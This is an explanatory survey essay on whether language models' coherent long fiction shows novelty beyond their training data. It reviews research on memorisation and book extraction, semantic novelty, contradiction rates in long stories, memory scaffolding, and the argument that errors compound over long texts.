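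A model's confidence is not a reliable sign of copying. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) had a Pythia model continue Wikipedia extracts on four technical subjects and picked out runs of six tokens in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. Only 41 per cent of these runs occurred in the Pile, the model's training data, with a range from 25 per cent for nuclear physics to 67 per cent for drugs. The search index split words into tokens differently from the model, so it probably missed some matches. Even so, the results suggest that a model can give a very high probability to a phrase that is not in its training data.

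### Whole books in storage

Averages can hide extreme cases. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose parameters anyone can download on text from 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability that it would write exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

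That threshold is harder to reach than it looks, because a model that gave each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 90 per cent would reach only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The researchers also checked the threshold on books published after the models were trained. In one 2025 novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached even a trillionth of it.

Most of the models had memorised little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984* almost completely. About 43 per cent of the Harry Potter book lies in passages that the model would reproduce at least half the time. Cooper and colleagues got it to write out nearly the whole book from the first few words of the first chapter. The same model had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of random passages from the collection the books came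 from, so a model with a low average rate of copying can still have memorised nearly all of some novels.

Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the measured probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a copy with at most five edits was 86 per cent. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports that closed commercial models from 2025, like open models, reproduced long, nearly exact stretches of some books, though most tests extracted little text.

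These findings don't make it likely that the story of Ines is a copy. The long copies came mostly from often-repeated text or from prompts taken from the book itself, and a request for a story about promise-stones involves neither. But fluency over many pages doesn't prove that a model composed them. Anyone who presents a coherent text as evidence should first search for existing copies, including ones with small differences.

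### Comparing meanings

Counting n-grams can easily overstate how much of a text is new. If someone copies a 100-word passage and replaces every tenth word with a synonym, each of its 91 ten-word sequences contains exactly one replaced word. All of them may therefore count as new, although 90 per cent of the words are copied. A full paraphrase would share even fewer short sequences with the original, while still saying the same thing.

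New wording doesn't imply new ideas. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined the Creativity Index, a score that rises as a text shares fewer n-grams with a large collection of web text. Film plots by people scored higher on average (0.72) than plots by language models (0.53). But the scores were nearly the same for unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems (0.76 and 0.75), and the same for accepted and rejected research papers (0.71). Lu and colleagues conclude that the index mainly measures variety of vocabulary. They also found that changing the range of n-gram lengths could change the gap between two texts' scores by a factor of two.

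Davydov and colleagues tried to measure how new the content itself is. They define a text's semantic novelty as one minus its cosine similarity to the most similar training text. Finding that text in a collection this large is the hard part, and they do it in stages.

The study first splits the whole training collection of the SmolLM models into overlapping pieces of 512 tokens and turns each piece into a list of numbers. The lists and their search indexes take up about 20 terabytes. For each generated text, a program then retrieves the 100 pieces whose lists are most similar to the text's own.

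One list for a whole piece is a rough summary, so a slower program then reranks the candidates. It cuts the generated text and the candidates into chunks of 50 to 500 tokens and compares them token by token. The score of a generated chunk is its highest similarity to any candidate. Fetching 100 pieces seems to be enough, because candidates that were initially ranked near the bottom rarely ranked first after reranking.

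The last stage is to calibrate the scores against human writing, because even human text that is certainly not in the collection scores well above zero. Davydov and colleagues divide each chunk's score by the median human score for the same subject and chunk length. For instance, if a model's chunk scores 0.6 and that median is 0.5, its calibrated similarity is 1.2, which means the chunk is closer to the training data than new human writing usually is.

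In the main experiment, the models either were given the first 1,000 tokens of one of 1,210 Reddit posts and scientific papers to continue, or wrote without a prompt. With a prompt, SmolLM's calibrated similarity was about 1, and the later SmolLM2's text was slightly closer to its training data. Without a prompt, both models' text was closer to their training data, especially over short chunks. Longer chunks of unprompted text were more novel for nearly all models. This may be because models begin with stock openings and then drift away from any particular document, though other explanations are possible.

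The prompted condition is more relevant to the argument from fiction, because a user who invents a village also supplies a prompt. In that condition, the models' text was about as novel in content as a person's, which is a good result for small models. But the prompts were ordinary posts and papers, so the result doesn't show how novel the continuation of a very strange prompt would be.

Davydov and colleagues conclude that models draw on their training data over much longer stretches than n-gram counts had suggested. A 300-token chunk that retells a training document in other words shares hardly any long n-grams with it, but the lists of numbers for the two texts are still similar. The comparison with earlier work isn't exact, because Merrill and colleagues studied Pythia. Similar content is also weaker evidence of reuse than a shared 50-word sequence, since two people who have never read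 each other's work will write similar explanations of why the sky is blue.

Davydov and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning on requests and suitable replies, made generated text more novel on school mathematics, questions about common misconceptions and rewriting tasks. The effect was clearest for SmolLM2. They counted only correct answers, but one of their examples suggests that this filter was rather loose. When asked what happens if you swallow gum, the untuned model replied that it isn't harmful, while the tuned model warned of a blocked digestive system. Both answers passed as correct, although the benchmark's own answer is that the gum passes through. The tuned model's answer was more novel, with a calibrated similarity of 0.51 compared with 4.88 for the untuned model's, but it was arguably worse.

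The SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters stayed closer to its training data than the one with 360 million. This agrees with what Merrill and colleagues found for wording. Both models are very small compared with those behind well-known chatbots.

### The same plot again

A model's texts can also be compared with each other, which measures diversity rather than novelty. McCoy and colleagues note that a program that recites a different training text every time is diverse but not novel, and that the reverse is true of one that always writes the same new sentence. Most studies of machine-written plots measure diversity.

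In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the beginning of a very short story by Franz Kafka, in which a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way. In Kafka's ending, the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations resembled this ending. The policeman told the man to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery as a landmark. Any one of these would seem a good continuation to someone who hadn't seen the others.

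To measure such echoes, Xu and colleagues divide a story into segments. After each segment j they have a model write 20 alternative continuations, and GPT-4 checks how many of them contain something like a later segment i of the original. If p(i, j) is that share, the score of segment i is

SG(i) = −Σⱼ λʲ log p(i, j) / Σⱼ λʲ, with j running from 1 to i − 1 and λ = 0.9.

An event that appears in half of the continuations adds −log 0.5, or 0.69, to the weighted average, while one that appears in only one continuation out of 20 adds 3.0. The weights λʲ are larger for echoes that occur early, when the model has been given little of the story. A high score therefore means that the model would rarely have generated the event by itself.

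Across 100 stories and television plots, human writing scored much higher than writing by GPT-4 and Llama 3. The two models' stories also overlapped with each other. When Xu and colleagues scored Llama 3's stories against GPT-4's continuations instead of Llama 3's own, the scores rose by only 0.6 to 1.6 points. Human stories scored more than 6 points higher.

This comparison is a little unfair to the models because it checks both model and human stories only against stories by models. A hundred people asked to continue Kafka's story might also send the man left at the bakery. The study shows that human plots are improbable under these models, but it doesn't measure how often people repeat each other's plots.

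A similar problem affects a better-known claim that models' replies are alike. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 replies to each of 100 open-ended requests from every model they tested. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity among one model's replies to a request was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar replies. When asked for a metaphor about time, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group of replies was about weaving. Replies to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but the revised paper acknowledges that these are not a matched baseline.

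In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison, with pairs of replies that answer the same request with different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity because they answered the same question in a similar style. The pairs from the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared question and style do not explain all of the similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time. Rivers appeared in 80.5 per cent of the replies, but many rarer images also appeared, such as sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. Changing the prompt made the replies more diverse. Neither study collected human replies.

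None of these results measures distance from the training data. A hundred stories in which the policeman says "second left" could all be unlike anything in it. But the results do suggest that what is unusual in a story like Ines's may come mostly from the user, who invents the promise-stones and the brother who cannot speak. Where the request leaves a choice open, the model will probably choose something it would put into many other stories, such as a kindly neighbour or a lesson learned by evening. This doesn't weaken the argument much, since the model still has to work out what the user's odd rule implies. But the evidence is in how the model handles that rule, and the rest of the story adds little to it.

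### Is the new wording also sensible?

The argument depends on the same passages being both new and coherent. A model's text could be fairly novel and fairly coherent on average without supporting the argument, if the most novel passages were the least coherent.

McCoy and colleagues examined the words GPT-2 made up and found that 96 per cent were well formed and 94 per cent were used grammatically. The meaning of GPT-2's text was less reliable. For example, one text converted 100 Kenyan shillings into £4.00 but 200 shillings into £2.50.

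*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied this question in fiction. Two fully open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote passages similar in content to 50 passages from *New Yorker* stories. Twenty-six professional writers then judged whether individual expressions made sense by themselves, made sense in the passage, and were original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three criteria. The study, including a small follow-up on newer models, collected 8,618 judgements.

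Most new wording, by people and models alike, is ordinary. Judges rated the expressions with the newest wording as not creative about 91 per cent of the time. But they said that an expression did not fit its passage in only about 8 per cent of all their judgements. Even if all of that 8 per cent had fallen on the newest expressions, more than four-fifths of the judgements on those expressions would still have been that they made sense in context.

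More worryingly, expressions with newer wording fitted their context less often in the models' passages, though in the human passages they fitted as well as any others. An increase of one standard deviation in the novelty score multiplied the odds of fitting by about 0.84 for OLMo and 0.62 for the larger and more recent OLMo-2. So at the level of single phrases, these models become less coherent as their wording becomes more novel, and people apparently don't. The follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 pointed the same way, but with five passages from each model the effect was not statistically significant.

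The experiment measured how new the phrases were, not how new the situations were. A strange metaphor could spoil a familiar scene, while a plain sentence about a stone disappearing could be exactly right in a story about a village nobody has written about. The trend is a reason to be cautious about the argument, but it doesn't test the argument directly.

### What remains unknown about closed models

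Outsiders can run only some of these tests on the most capable chatbots, because the training data is private. They can show that a passage is a copy by finding it in a published book, as Ahmed and colleagues did, but they can't show that a passage is new or compute its semantic novelty. For this reason, Saakyan and colleagues could only estimate the novelty of wording for GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. Researchers can measure how similar outputs are to each other without the training data, which is probably one reason why so much of the research on closed models is about diversity.

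Intuition about what training data contains can be wrong, so finding out whether a model made up a word requires searching the data. McCoy and colleagues searched GPT-2's training data for incorrect regular past tenses such as "teached" and found one for each of the 92 basic irregular verbs in English. GPT-2 could therefore have copied such a word, whereas linguists used to assume that a child who says "teached" must have made it up, because nobody around the child would have said it.

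It is also hard to extrapolate from the open models to commercial chatbots. Copying increased with size in both Pythia and SmolLM2, which suggests that much larger models copy more. But instruction tuning reduced copying, and every commercial chatbot has had a great deal of it. A developer could measure how much its own models copy by running these tests on them and their training data. Without such tests, the best evidence that a chatbot's story is new is that the request specified randomly chosen elements and the story depends on them throughout.

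## What coherence is and how long models keep it

The argument from fiction starts with the claim that models write coherent text. People use the word "coherent" for several qualities, and a passage can have some of them and lack others. The story of Ines might continue like this:

> Ines nailed the last rung into place, and one of her three stones was gone before she had put down the hammer. She set off for the hives with the other two knocking against her hip. Halfway up the hill a merchant asked her for honey, and she promised him six jars by Friday. The two stones clicked together as she walked on. Teo was waiting at the gate. "You look lighter," he called, and she laughed.

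The passage is fluent, because its sentences are grammatical and idiomatic. It is also locally coherent, meaning each sentence fits the few before it. Beekeepers sell honey, and Teo's remark suits someone who has just lost a stone. But the passage lacks global coherence, because it contradicts rules and facts from much earlier in the story. A new promise should have given Ines another stone, and Teo cannot speak. A writer could make the passage globally coherent by changing "the two stones" to "three stones" and giving Teo a slate to write on, but it still wouldn't have much literary quality.

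Global coherence and literary quality are also separate in real systems. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) observes that a model can keep a book's structure coherent while writing prose that sounds synthetic. *Fabula* (2026) reports that professional writers complain of clichés, missing subtext and moralising endings, none of which is an inconsistency. It also describes a blind experiment in which expert judges were impressed by short prose from models fine-tuned on particular authors. The argument from fiction needs global coherence, because a program that looked back only a few sentences could manage local coherence.

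Most studies measure global coherence by counting contradictions. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) counts a step in a story as inconsistent only if it establishes a fact that conflicts with an earlier one about the same thing at the same time, and nothing explains the change. Teo calling out from the gate is therefore consistent if a doctor has cured him in the meantime. But avoiding contradictions is a low standard, since a string of weather reports from different towns contains none. A vague story also scores well, because a detail like "a few stones" rarely conflicts with anything else in the text. In a coherent story, later events also depend on earlier ones, which is much harder to count.

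### What the reader and the prompt supply

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, define a continuity error as a statement in a story that the story's other statements imply is false. They then widen the definition so that the inference can also use the reader's beliefs. A story needn't mention that nobody can be in Lisbon and Oslo at the same moment, because readers know it. The same text can therefore be consistent for one reader and inconsistent for another. Readers also forgive many such errors. Arthur Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in two different places, and the Sherlock Holmes stories remained popular.

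Readers also miss most contradictions, even when looking for them. For *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories and paid two professional writers of web novels to find them. The writers studied a list of error types beforehand and found 17 per cent. Someone reading for pleasure would presumably find fewer.

This makes overall ratings of long texts weak evidence. The machine-written books in *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) averaged 49,000 words, and human raters gave them more than 4 out of 5 for coherence. But the raters judged each book from five sampled passages, and their agreement with one another was only 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

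If the prompt includes a detailed outline, much of the story's coherence comes from the user. Li, Guo and colleagues gave models four kinds of task. Most models made more errors when the prompt contained only a minimal plot than when it supplied an opening, a fuller outline, or a beginning and an ending.

A study can control for the reader by planting known contradictions and measuring how many the judges find, or by mixing in unlabeled human stories. It can also ask questions with definite answers, such as how many stones Ines carries at the end of the fifth scene, instead of asking for a rating. To control for the prompt, researchers can vary how much it specifies, give competing systems the same outline, and look mainly at consequences the prompt left open. The merchant's stones are better evidence than Teo's silence, because the user specified the silence.

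### Contradictions in stories of up to ten thousand words

Ahuja and colleagues built their test from old fairy tales, myths and other short stories. A language model picked out a fact from a story's first act and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. A program then joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts. For example, a princess who cannot swim in the first act might dive for a ring at the end. After people checked the results, the test had 207 flawed stories and 207 intact ones, with an average length of 731 words. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, told the two kinds apart 76 per cent of the time, the same as a group of English undergraduates. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, the best result was 61 per cent, where guessing gives about 50.

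They then used a version of this detector on stories that models had written. It flagged 14 per cent of the original tales. When models retold the tales in a modern setting, it flagged 27 per cent of the retellings by the best model and 53 per cent of those by the worst. In another task, models condensed 200 fairy tales to about 1,000 words each, and the rate rose from 31 per cent for the originals to at least 45 per cent for the summaries. One summary left out a dragon's brothers waking him partway through a year-long sleep, so the dragon chased the prince while still asleep.

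The detector was right only 74 per cent of the time, so these rates need correcting. If none of the original tales has a plot hole, the 14 per cent that it flagged are false alarms, and its overall accuracy implies that it finds about 62 per cent of real flaws. Correcting for both kinds of mistake leaves the best model's rate at about 27 per cent and raises the worst model's to about 81. This assumes that the detector works as well on retellings as on planted errors, which it may not. The models also weren't compared with people retelling the same tales. A human writer could also forget to have characters show surprise at a talking horse in a modern city, as happened in one retelling.

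*Lost in Stories* tests newer models on much longer texts. Li, Guo and colleagues wrote 2,000 prompts that asked for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini then searched each story for 19 kinds of contradiction and had to quote both conflicting passages. In one story, for example, a lady in Victorian London took out her iPhone. GPT-5 did best, with 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words, or about one in every eleven stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52, and a few models had more than 3. Mistakes about facts and about time were the most common.

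These rates are probably too low. In the test with planted errors, o4-mini found 55 per cent of them, and 88 per cent of its reports were correct, which suggests the true rates are about 1.6 times as high. Even at the higher rate, GPT-5 would average less than one contradiction per 50,000 words in stories of this length. This is strong evidence for the first step of the argument, although the prompts were ordinary story ideas, not chosen for their distance from the training data.

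The study has no human stories for comparison, and comparisons elsewhere have mixed results. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that humans wrote more cohesive narratives than models when both described the same sequences of film images. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), cites a study in which GPT-4's stories matched highly rated human ones in authenticity, empathy and emotional engagement, but a story can have these qualities even if it gets a date wrong.

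### What long novels might expose

Some critics think that counting contradictions misses the main weakness of machine-written fiction. Elkins (2026), in *Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?*, argues that fiction depends on "narrative causation", in which events surprise us when they happen and seem inevitable afterwards. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but Austen had already planted clues that Wickham was evasive and Darcy decent. Elkins thinks that a program that writes forwards, choosing each token based on earlier ones, is poorly suited to this, because nobody can judge a clue in chapter 3 until chapter 30 has been written.

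*A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, an essay by an engineering student, describes a related problem in long machine-written fiction. In the student's reading, events pile up without forming stages, and there is little sense of a narrator deciding what the reader may know. A passage that should build suspense often gives away the answer halfway through. Unreliable narrators are harder still, because the writer has to keep what happened separate from what the narrator believes happened. The student suggests that models have little to learn structural decisions from, because finished novels contain the results of those decisions but hardly any trace of how the author made them.

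This evidence consists of one reader's impressions and an argument about how the programs work. Elkins also cites a benchmark in which models checked claims about novels. They were 59.8 per cent accurate when a single sentence was enough to check the claim and 41.6 per cent accurate when the whole book was needed. The benchmark measures reading rather than writing, and the models date from 2024.

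Writing forwards also doesn't, in principle, prevent a model from plotting a novel well, because any probability distribution over whole texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities. Bottou and Schölkopf's perfect model would plant the clue in chapter 3 as often as good novels do. But real models are imperfect, and a program that only adds tokens can't go back to plant a clue it turns out to need, which human novelists often do.

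The critics may be right that models lack a novelist's sense of purpose, but the argument from fiction could still stand. A model can apply the rule about promises correctly to forty characters in a story without a point. The story would be evidence that the model can apply a rule, but not that it can plan a novel.

### What outlines, notes and revision add

Developers of story-writing systems now surround the model with other programs, known as scaffolding, that handle planning and memory. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, describe a typical recent system. The model first writes an outline, which stays fixed, and then writes one chapter at a time. After each chapter it updates three sets of notes: the current state of every character, past events that may matter later, and what the story has set up but not yet resolved. For Ines, it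 might note that she carries three stones and that the merchant expects honey on Friday. The prompt for each new chapter contains the outline and the notes but no earlier chapters, though the model can look those up and correct them. For one novel of 110,700 words, the final notes came to about 18,500 words.

Wan and Chen compared this with a simpler method, in which the model rewrites a summary of the story after every chapter. Both methods used the same outlines. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, searched roughly the last 10,000 words of each story for contradictions with anything earlier. The table shows how many it reported per 10,000 words.

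| Model and memory | 10,000-word stories | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, structured notes | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, structured notes | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

With structured notes, the rate of reported contradictions was no higher at 100,000 words than at 20,000. This is a good result, because a story ten times as long has about a hundred times as many pairs of facts that could conflict. At 7.2 per 10,000 words, a 100,000-word novel would still contain about 70 contradictions.

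The models did much of this without scaffolding. When they wrote a 10,000-word story in one go, the rates were 9.3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 8.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna, so structured notes removed about a third of the reported contradictions for DeepSeek and a seventh for Luna. Both models could still write out reasoning before they began. Unaided, the models had more trouble with length. Only 21 per cent of DeepSeek's first attempts and 74 per cent of Luna's came within a fifth of the requested 10,000 words. Wan and Chen have no unaided stories at 100,000 words, so the flat rates in the table describe models with scaffolding.

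Wan and Chen removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered for stories of 20,000 words. DeepSeek's rate rose from 8.4 to 9.4 without the notes, and to 9.8 without the tools for searching, rereading and correcting earlier chapters. The models rarely used the correction tool, at most 2.3 times per story on average, so the benefit came much more from remembering and rereading than from revision.

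Scaffolding also introduces errors. In one story with a running summary, the summary listed a character born in 1961 as "born approximately 1963", and a late chapter then gave her date of birth as 6 February 1963. In a story with structured notes, Bishop Armitage's name changed to Bishop Haldane in the fifth chapter. The notes recorded the new name, and the later chapters kept using it.

*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to stop such mistakes before they enter the notes. For each scene, the system works out what must be true beforehand, what must change and what must stay the same. It checks the draft against this list and has the model rewrite any sentences that conflict with it. Only scenes that pass enter the memory. In a test on 20 prompts, this halved the error rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 12,000 words, from 0.66 to 0.33 errors per 10,000 words.

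The same model, writing alone at about the same length, scored 6.2 on the comparable measure in Wan and Chen's study, more than nine times as high. The two studies used different judges and instructions, which can greatly affect the results. In one of Wan and Chen's checks, changing the instruction about which chapters to examine nearly tripled the number of reports. Their judge found 119 of 120 planted contradictions, but it also reported one of the expected type in a quarter of the control passages, which contained none. It often counted a single contradiction under several headings. Error rates are therefore useful for comparing systems within a study, but not for estimating how many mistakes a typical story contains.

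Human readers may not notice the improvement. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), people rated 15 long stories, and a system with structured memory did best overall. But on the coherence of the story's world, it scored 86 out of 100, while a simpler method that kept the full earlier text in the prompt scored 88. The raters differed by 5.5 points on average, so neither method was clearly better on coherence.

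### The compounding-error argument

A well-known argument implies that long coherent texts should hardly exist. Suppose that each token has a probability ε of being an error that makes the text unacceptable, and that a text never recovers from one. The probability that a text of n tokens is still acceptable is then

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer who co-wrote the convex-hull study described earlier, used this formula in talks in 2023 to argue that models which write token by token are doomed. With ε = 0.001, the formula implies that 37 per cent of texts stay coherent for 1,000 tokens, but only about 0.005 per cent do for 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words.

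The arithmetic is right, but it depends on errors being independent and equally likely in every text. Suppose half of all texts carry no risk and the other half have an ε of 0.002. The average is still 0.001, but half of all texts now reach 10,000 tokens without an error. The risk also varies within a text. Once a model has written the first half of the word "ladder", it is unlikely to get the second half wrong. Li, Guo and colleagues measured entropy, or how spread out the next-token probabilities are, in two Qwen models. Entropy was higher in passages with contradictions than in the text as a whole, by 12 per cent in one model and 19 per cent in the other.

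The assumption that errors are irreversible matters even more. Let cₜ be the probability that the text is coherent at token t, and let r be the probability, at each token, that a text in a lapse gets back on track. Then

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − ε)cₜ + r(1 − cₜ).

In the long run, lapses and repairs balance, and c settles at r/(r + ε). With ε = 0.001 and r = 0.05, that is 0.05/0.051, or about 98 per cent. A lapse lasts 20 tokens on average, and a text of 10,000 tokens contains about ten of them. If repairs were as rare as errors, the text would be coherent only half the time. With no repairs, c would follow LeCun's formula.

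The two formulas measure different things. Repairs don't change the chance that a text of 10,000 tokens contains no lapse at all, which is 0.005 per cent. That chance could be what matters for a mathematical proof, where one false step can ruin everything after it, but a story can survive ten brief lapses.

What counts as a repair is less clear in a story, because the wrong words stay on the page. A later sentence can explain them, for instance by mentioning that Teo's voice came back in the spring. Or the story can continue from the correct facts without mentioning the mistake. Neither works for some errors. If Ines loses a stone she should have kept, every later count is wrong until the story corrects it.

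Wan and Chen's figures suggest that most contradictions do not make a story incoherent. Their judge reported about eight in each 10,000-word story that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote alone. If each one had made its story incoherent, and they had occurred at random, only about one story in 3,000 would have stayed coherent. The same judge rated the stories' writing quality 9.2 out of 10 on average. The count of eight includes false alarms, and a model's rating of another model's prose is weak evidence, but these problems can hardly explain such a high average if nearly every story was incoherent.

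### Does leaving the distribution imply incoherence?

In an online exchange about LeCun's claim, one participant tried to support it with information theory. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability of about e^(−nH) under the distribution of human writing, where H is the average surprise per token. A typical text from a model that imitates human writing imperfectly has a probability of about e^(−n(H + τ)) under that distribution, where τ depends on how the model's writing differs from human writing. If τ is positive, the model's text becomes less typical of human writing as it gets longer. With τ = 0.01, a text of 3,000 tokens is e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times less probable than a typical human text of that length. The participant concluded that a model must generalise very far from its training data to keep producing good long texts, and saw no reason to expect that it could.

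Another participant accepted the calculation but not the conclusion. If two sources differ at all, the probabilities they give to long sequences diverge exponentially, even if neither source makes mistakes. Suppose that a careful author always writes "whilst" where other people write "while" 19 times out of 20. After 50 such choices, the author's text is, by other people's habits, 19⁵⁰ times less probable than the same text with "while" throughout, but it is still coherent. On this view, coherence depends on whether each continuation makes sense given what came before, so an imitator could be a new writer with its own habits rather than a copy of an existing person.

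The reply is right that distance from the distribution of human writing does not imply incoherence. The sign of τ is also uncertain, because *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* reports that human text is less predictable than model text. But the reply doesn't settle whether real models continue sensibly in unfamiliar places. The first participant had tested this by letting GPT-4 play chess against Stockfish, a strong chess program. GPT-4 played legal and decent moves until about move 25, then wrote a fluent analysis that recommended three illegal moves. Chess is a stricter test of global coherence than fiction because a charitable reading can't excuse an illegal move. By the end, the first participant had moved away from "doomed", but still expected to be surprised if text alone taught models the structure of human thought.

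### What happens after an error

Whether errors compound in practice depends on how a model continues from its own mistakes. Repetition is the clearest evidence that they can. Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed in 2019 that GPT-2 often got stuck repeating a phrase if a program always chose the most probable continuation. Each repetition made the next one more probable. Drawing tokens at random from the more probable ones largely prevented this. Some recent models still have the problem. *How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026), a study of four-chapter stories, excluded several models after pilot tests because their texts broke off, repeated themselves or switched languages.

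Tianxing He and colleagues found opposing evidence around the same time. They gave language models damaged openings, such as text with its words in scrambled order. The continuations were much closer to normal text than the openings were, and the damage did not grow as the text got longer. The researchers called this self-recovery, but it applies to fluency and local coherence, so a model can go back to writing well-formed sentences and still get the number of stones wrong.

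In 2025, Akshit Sinha and colleagues studied errors of the second kind in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named some of the words at every turn and asked for the running total. The task requires correct bookkeeping over many turns, but no planning or outside knowledge. To separate the effect of past errors from the effect of length, they also wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the more often the model got the next step wrong. They called this effect self-conditioning and found it in larger models too.

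Next-token training would plausibly produce this effect, because a text with many wrong sums usually continues with more wrong sums, just as Bottou and Schölkopf's mediocre student goes on giving mediocre answers. But the effect largely vanished in models trained to write out their reasoning before each answer, which also completed far more steps. Since these models also write token by token, writing that way doesn't necessarily make errors compound.

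One mistake in a running total throws off every later total, so the finding may not carry over to fiction. In long stories, errors don't seem to compound that way. If they did, their number should grow faster than the length of the story, but Li, Guo and colleagues found roughly proportional growth. They also found that contradictions clustered near the middle of stories rather than at the end. Both findings could be partly due to the checker, because judges of whole stories seem to miss more as the text gets longer. In an early trial by Wan and Chen, the number of reported contradictions less than tripled when the stories became five times as long. With their later method, they checked only the last 10,000 words, which avoids most of this problem, and still found no steady rise when structured notes were used.

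The notes may be part of the reason, because they keep most of the earlier prose, including its mistakes, out of the prompt. To test a model alone, researchers could take a half-finished story about the village, make a second copy in which Ines has one stone too many, and have the model finish each several hundred times. If the stories finished from the copy with the error contained more unrelated mistakes, such as Teo speaking or a merchant promising deliveries without gaining any stones, errors would compound in fiction too.

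## Why training success does not fix behaviour in distant regions

Training adjusts a language model to predict its training texts well, and hardly any of those texts resemble the story of Ines. Two models can therefore do equally well in training and still write very different things about her village. One might keep the stones in order for forty pages, while the other loses count in the second paragraph. The argument from fiction attributes coherence to structure that the model extracted from its training texts. Since both models fit those texts, something else has to explain why training so often produces the coherent one.

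### What a rare failure costs

The training loss of a model is the average of −log q(x) over the training texts, where q(x) is the probability that the model gives to text x. If p is the training distribution, the expected loss has two parts:

average of −log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

The first part, the entropy H(p), is how unpredictable the texts are in themselves, and no model can get below it. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the extra cost of the model's mistakes:

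KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)], summed over all texts x.

The divergence is zero if the model's probabilities equal the true ones and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Suppose writers follow "Ines picked up the" with "stone" half the time and "pebble" the other half, and a model gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is then 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats.

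Every text counts in proportion to its probability. Take a set of openings with which a fraction δ of all texts begin, and a model that is perfect except in how it continues them. The probabilities of the openings cancel in the ratio p(x)/q(x), which leaves

KL(p‖q) = δ · K,

where K is the average divergence between the true continuations of these openings and the model's.

If, as guessed earlier, one text in a billion is a story in which promises turn into objects, then δ is 10⁻⁹. If K is 20 nats, the right continuations typically get about half a billion times (e²⁰) less probability than they should, which adds 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats to the loss. The model could offset this by raising the probability of one correct token in each text by one part in fifty million. K could be much larger over a long story, but even 5,000 nats would add only 5 × 10⁻⁶ nats to the loss.

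Testing the model on new texts from the same distribution would probably not reveal the failure either. The chance that a million test texts include even one of these openings is about one in a thousand.

### Two rules in one language

If δ is exactly zero, the failure adds nothing to the loss, and no amount of data can reveal it. Statisticians call a property identifiable if the data distribution uniquely determines it. How a model continues an opening that never occurs is not identifiable.

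*Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with a small artificial language. Its texts are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, or aⁿbⁿ for short. Two rules define the language. The first is that a text has as many a's as b's, and the second is that no a comes after a b. The researchers trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most current chatbots, on every text of the language with up to 256 letters. Then they gave the networks openings that no text in the language begins with. An opening such as abaa already breaks the second rule, but a network can still satisfy the first by adding two b's.

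The test openings had eight letters. Across 20 training runs, an average of 43.7 per cent of the completed texts had equal numbers of a's and b's. The loss cannot have favoured this balance, because such openings never occurred in training.

To show how little the loss constrains this behaviour, Reizinger and colleagues trained two further sets of networks with extra examples of impossible openings. One set was trained on completions with unequal numbers of letters and kept the rule in 0 per cent of cases. The other was trained on completions with equal numbers and kept it in 83 per cent. Their losses on ordinary texts were 0.0223 and 0.0199, compared with 0.0215 for normal training. Networks with very similar losses can therefore behave very differently. The experiment doesn't show that normal training would ever produce a network that scores zero, because those networks needed deliberately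 bad examples.

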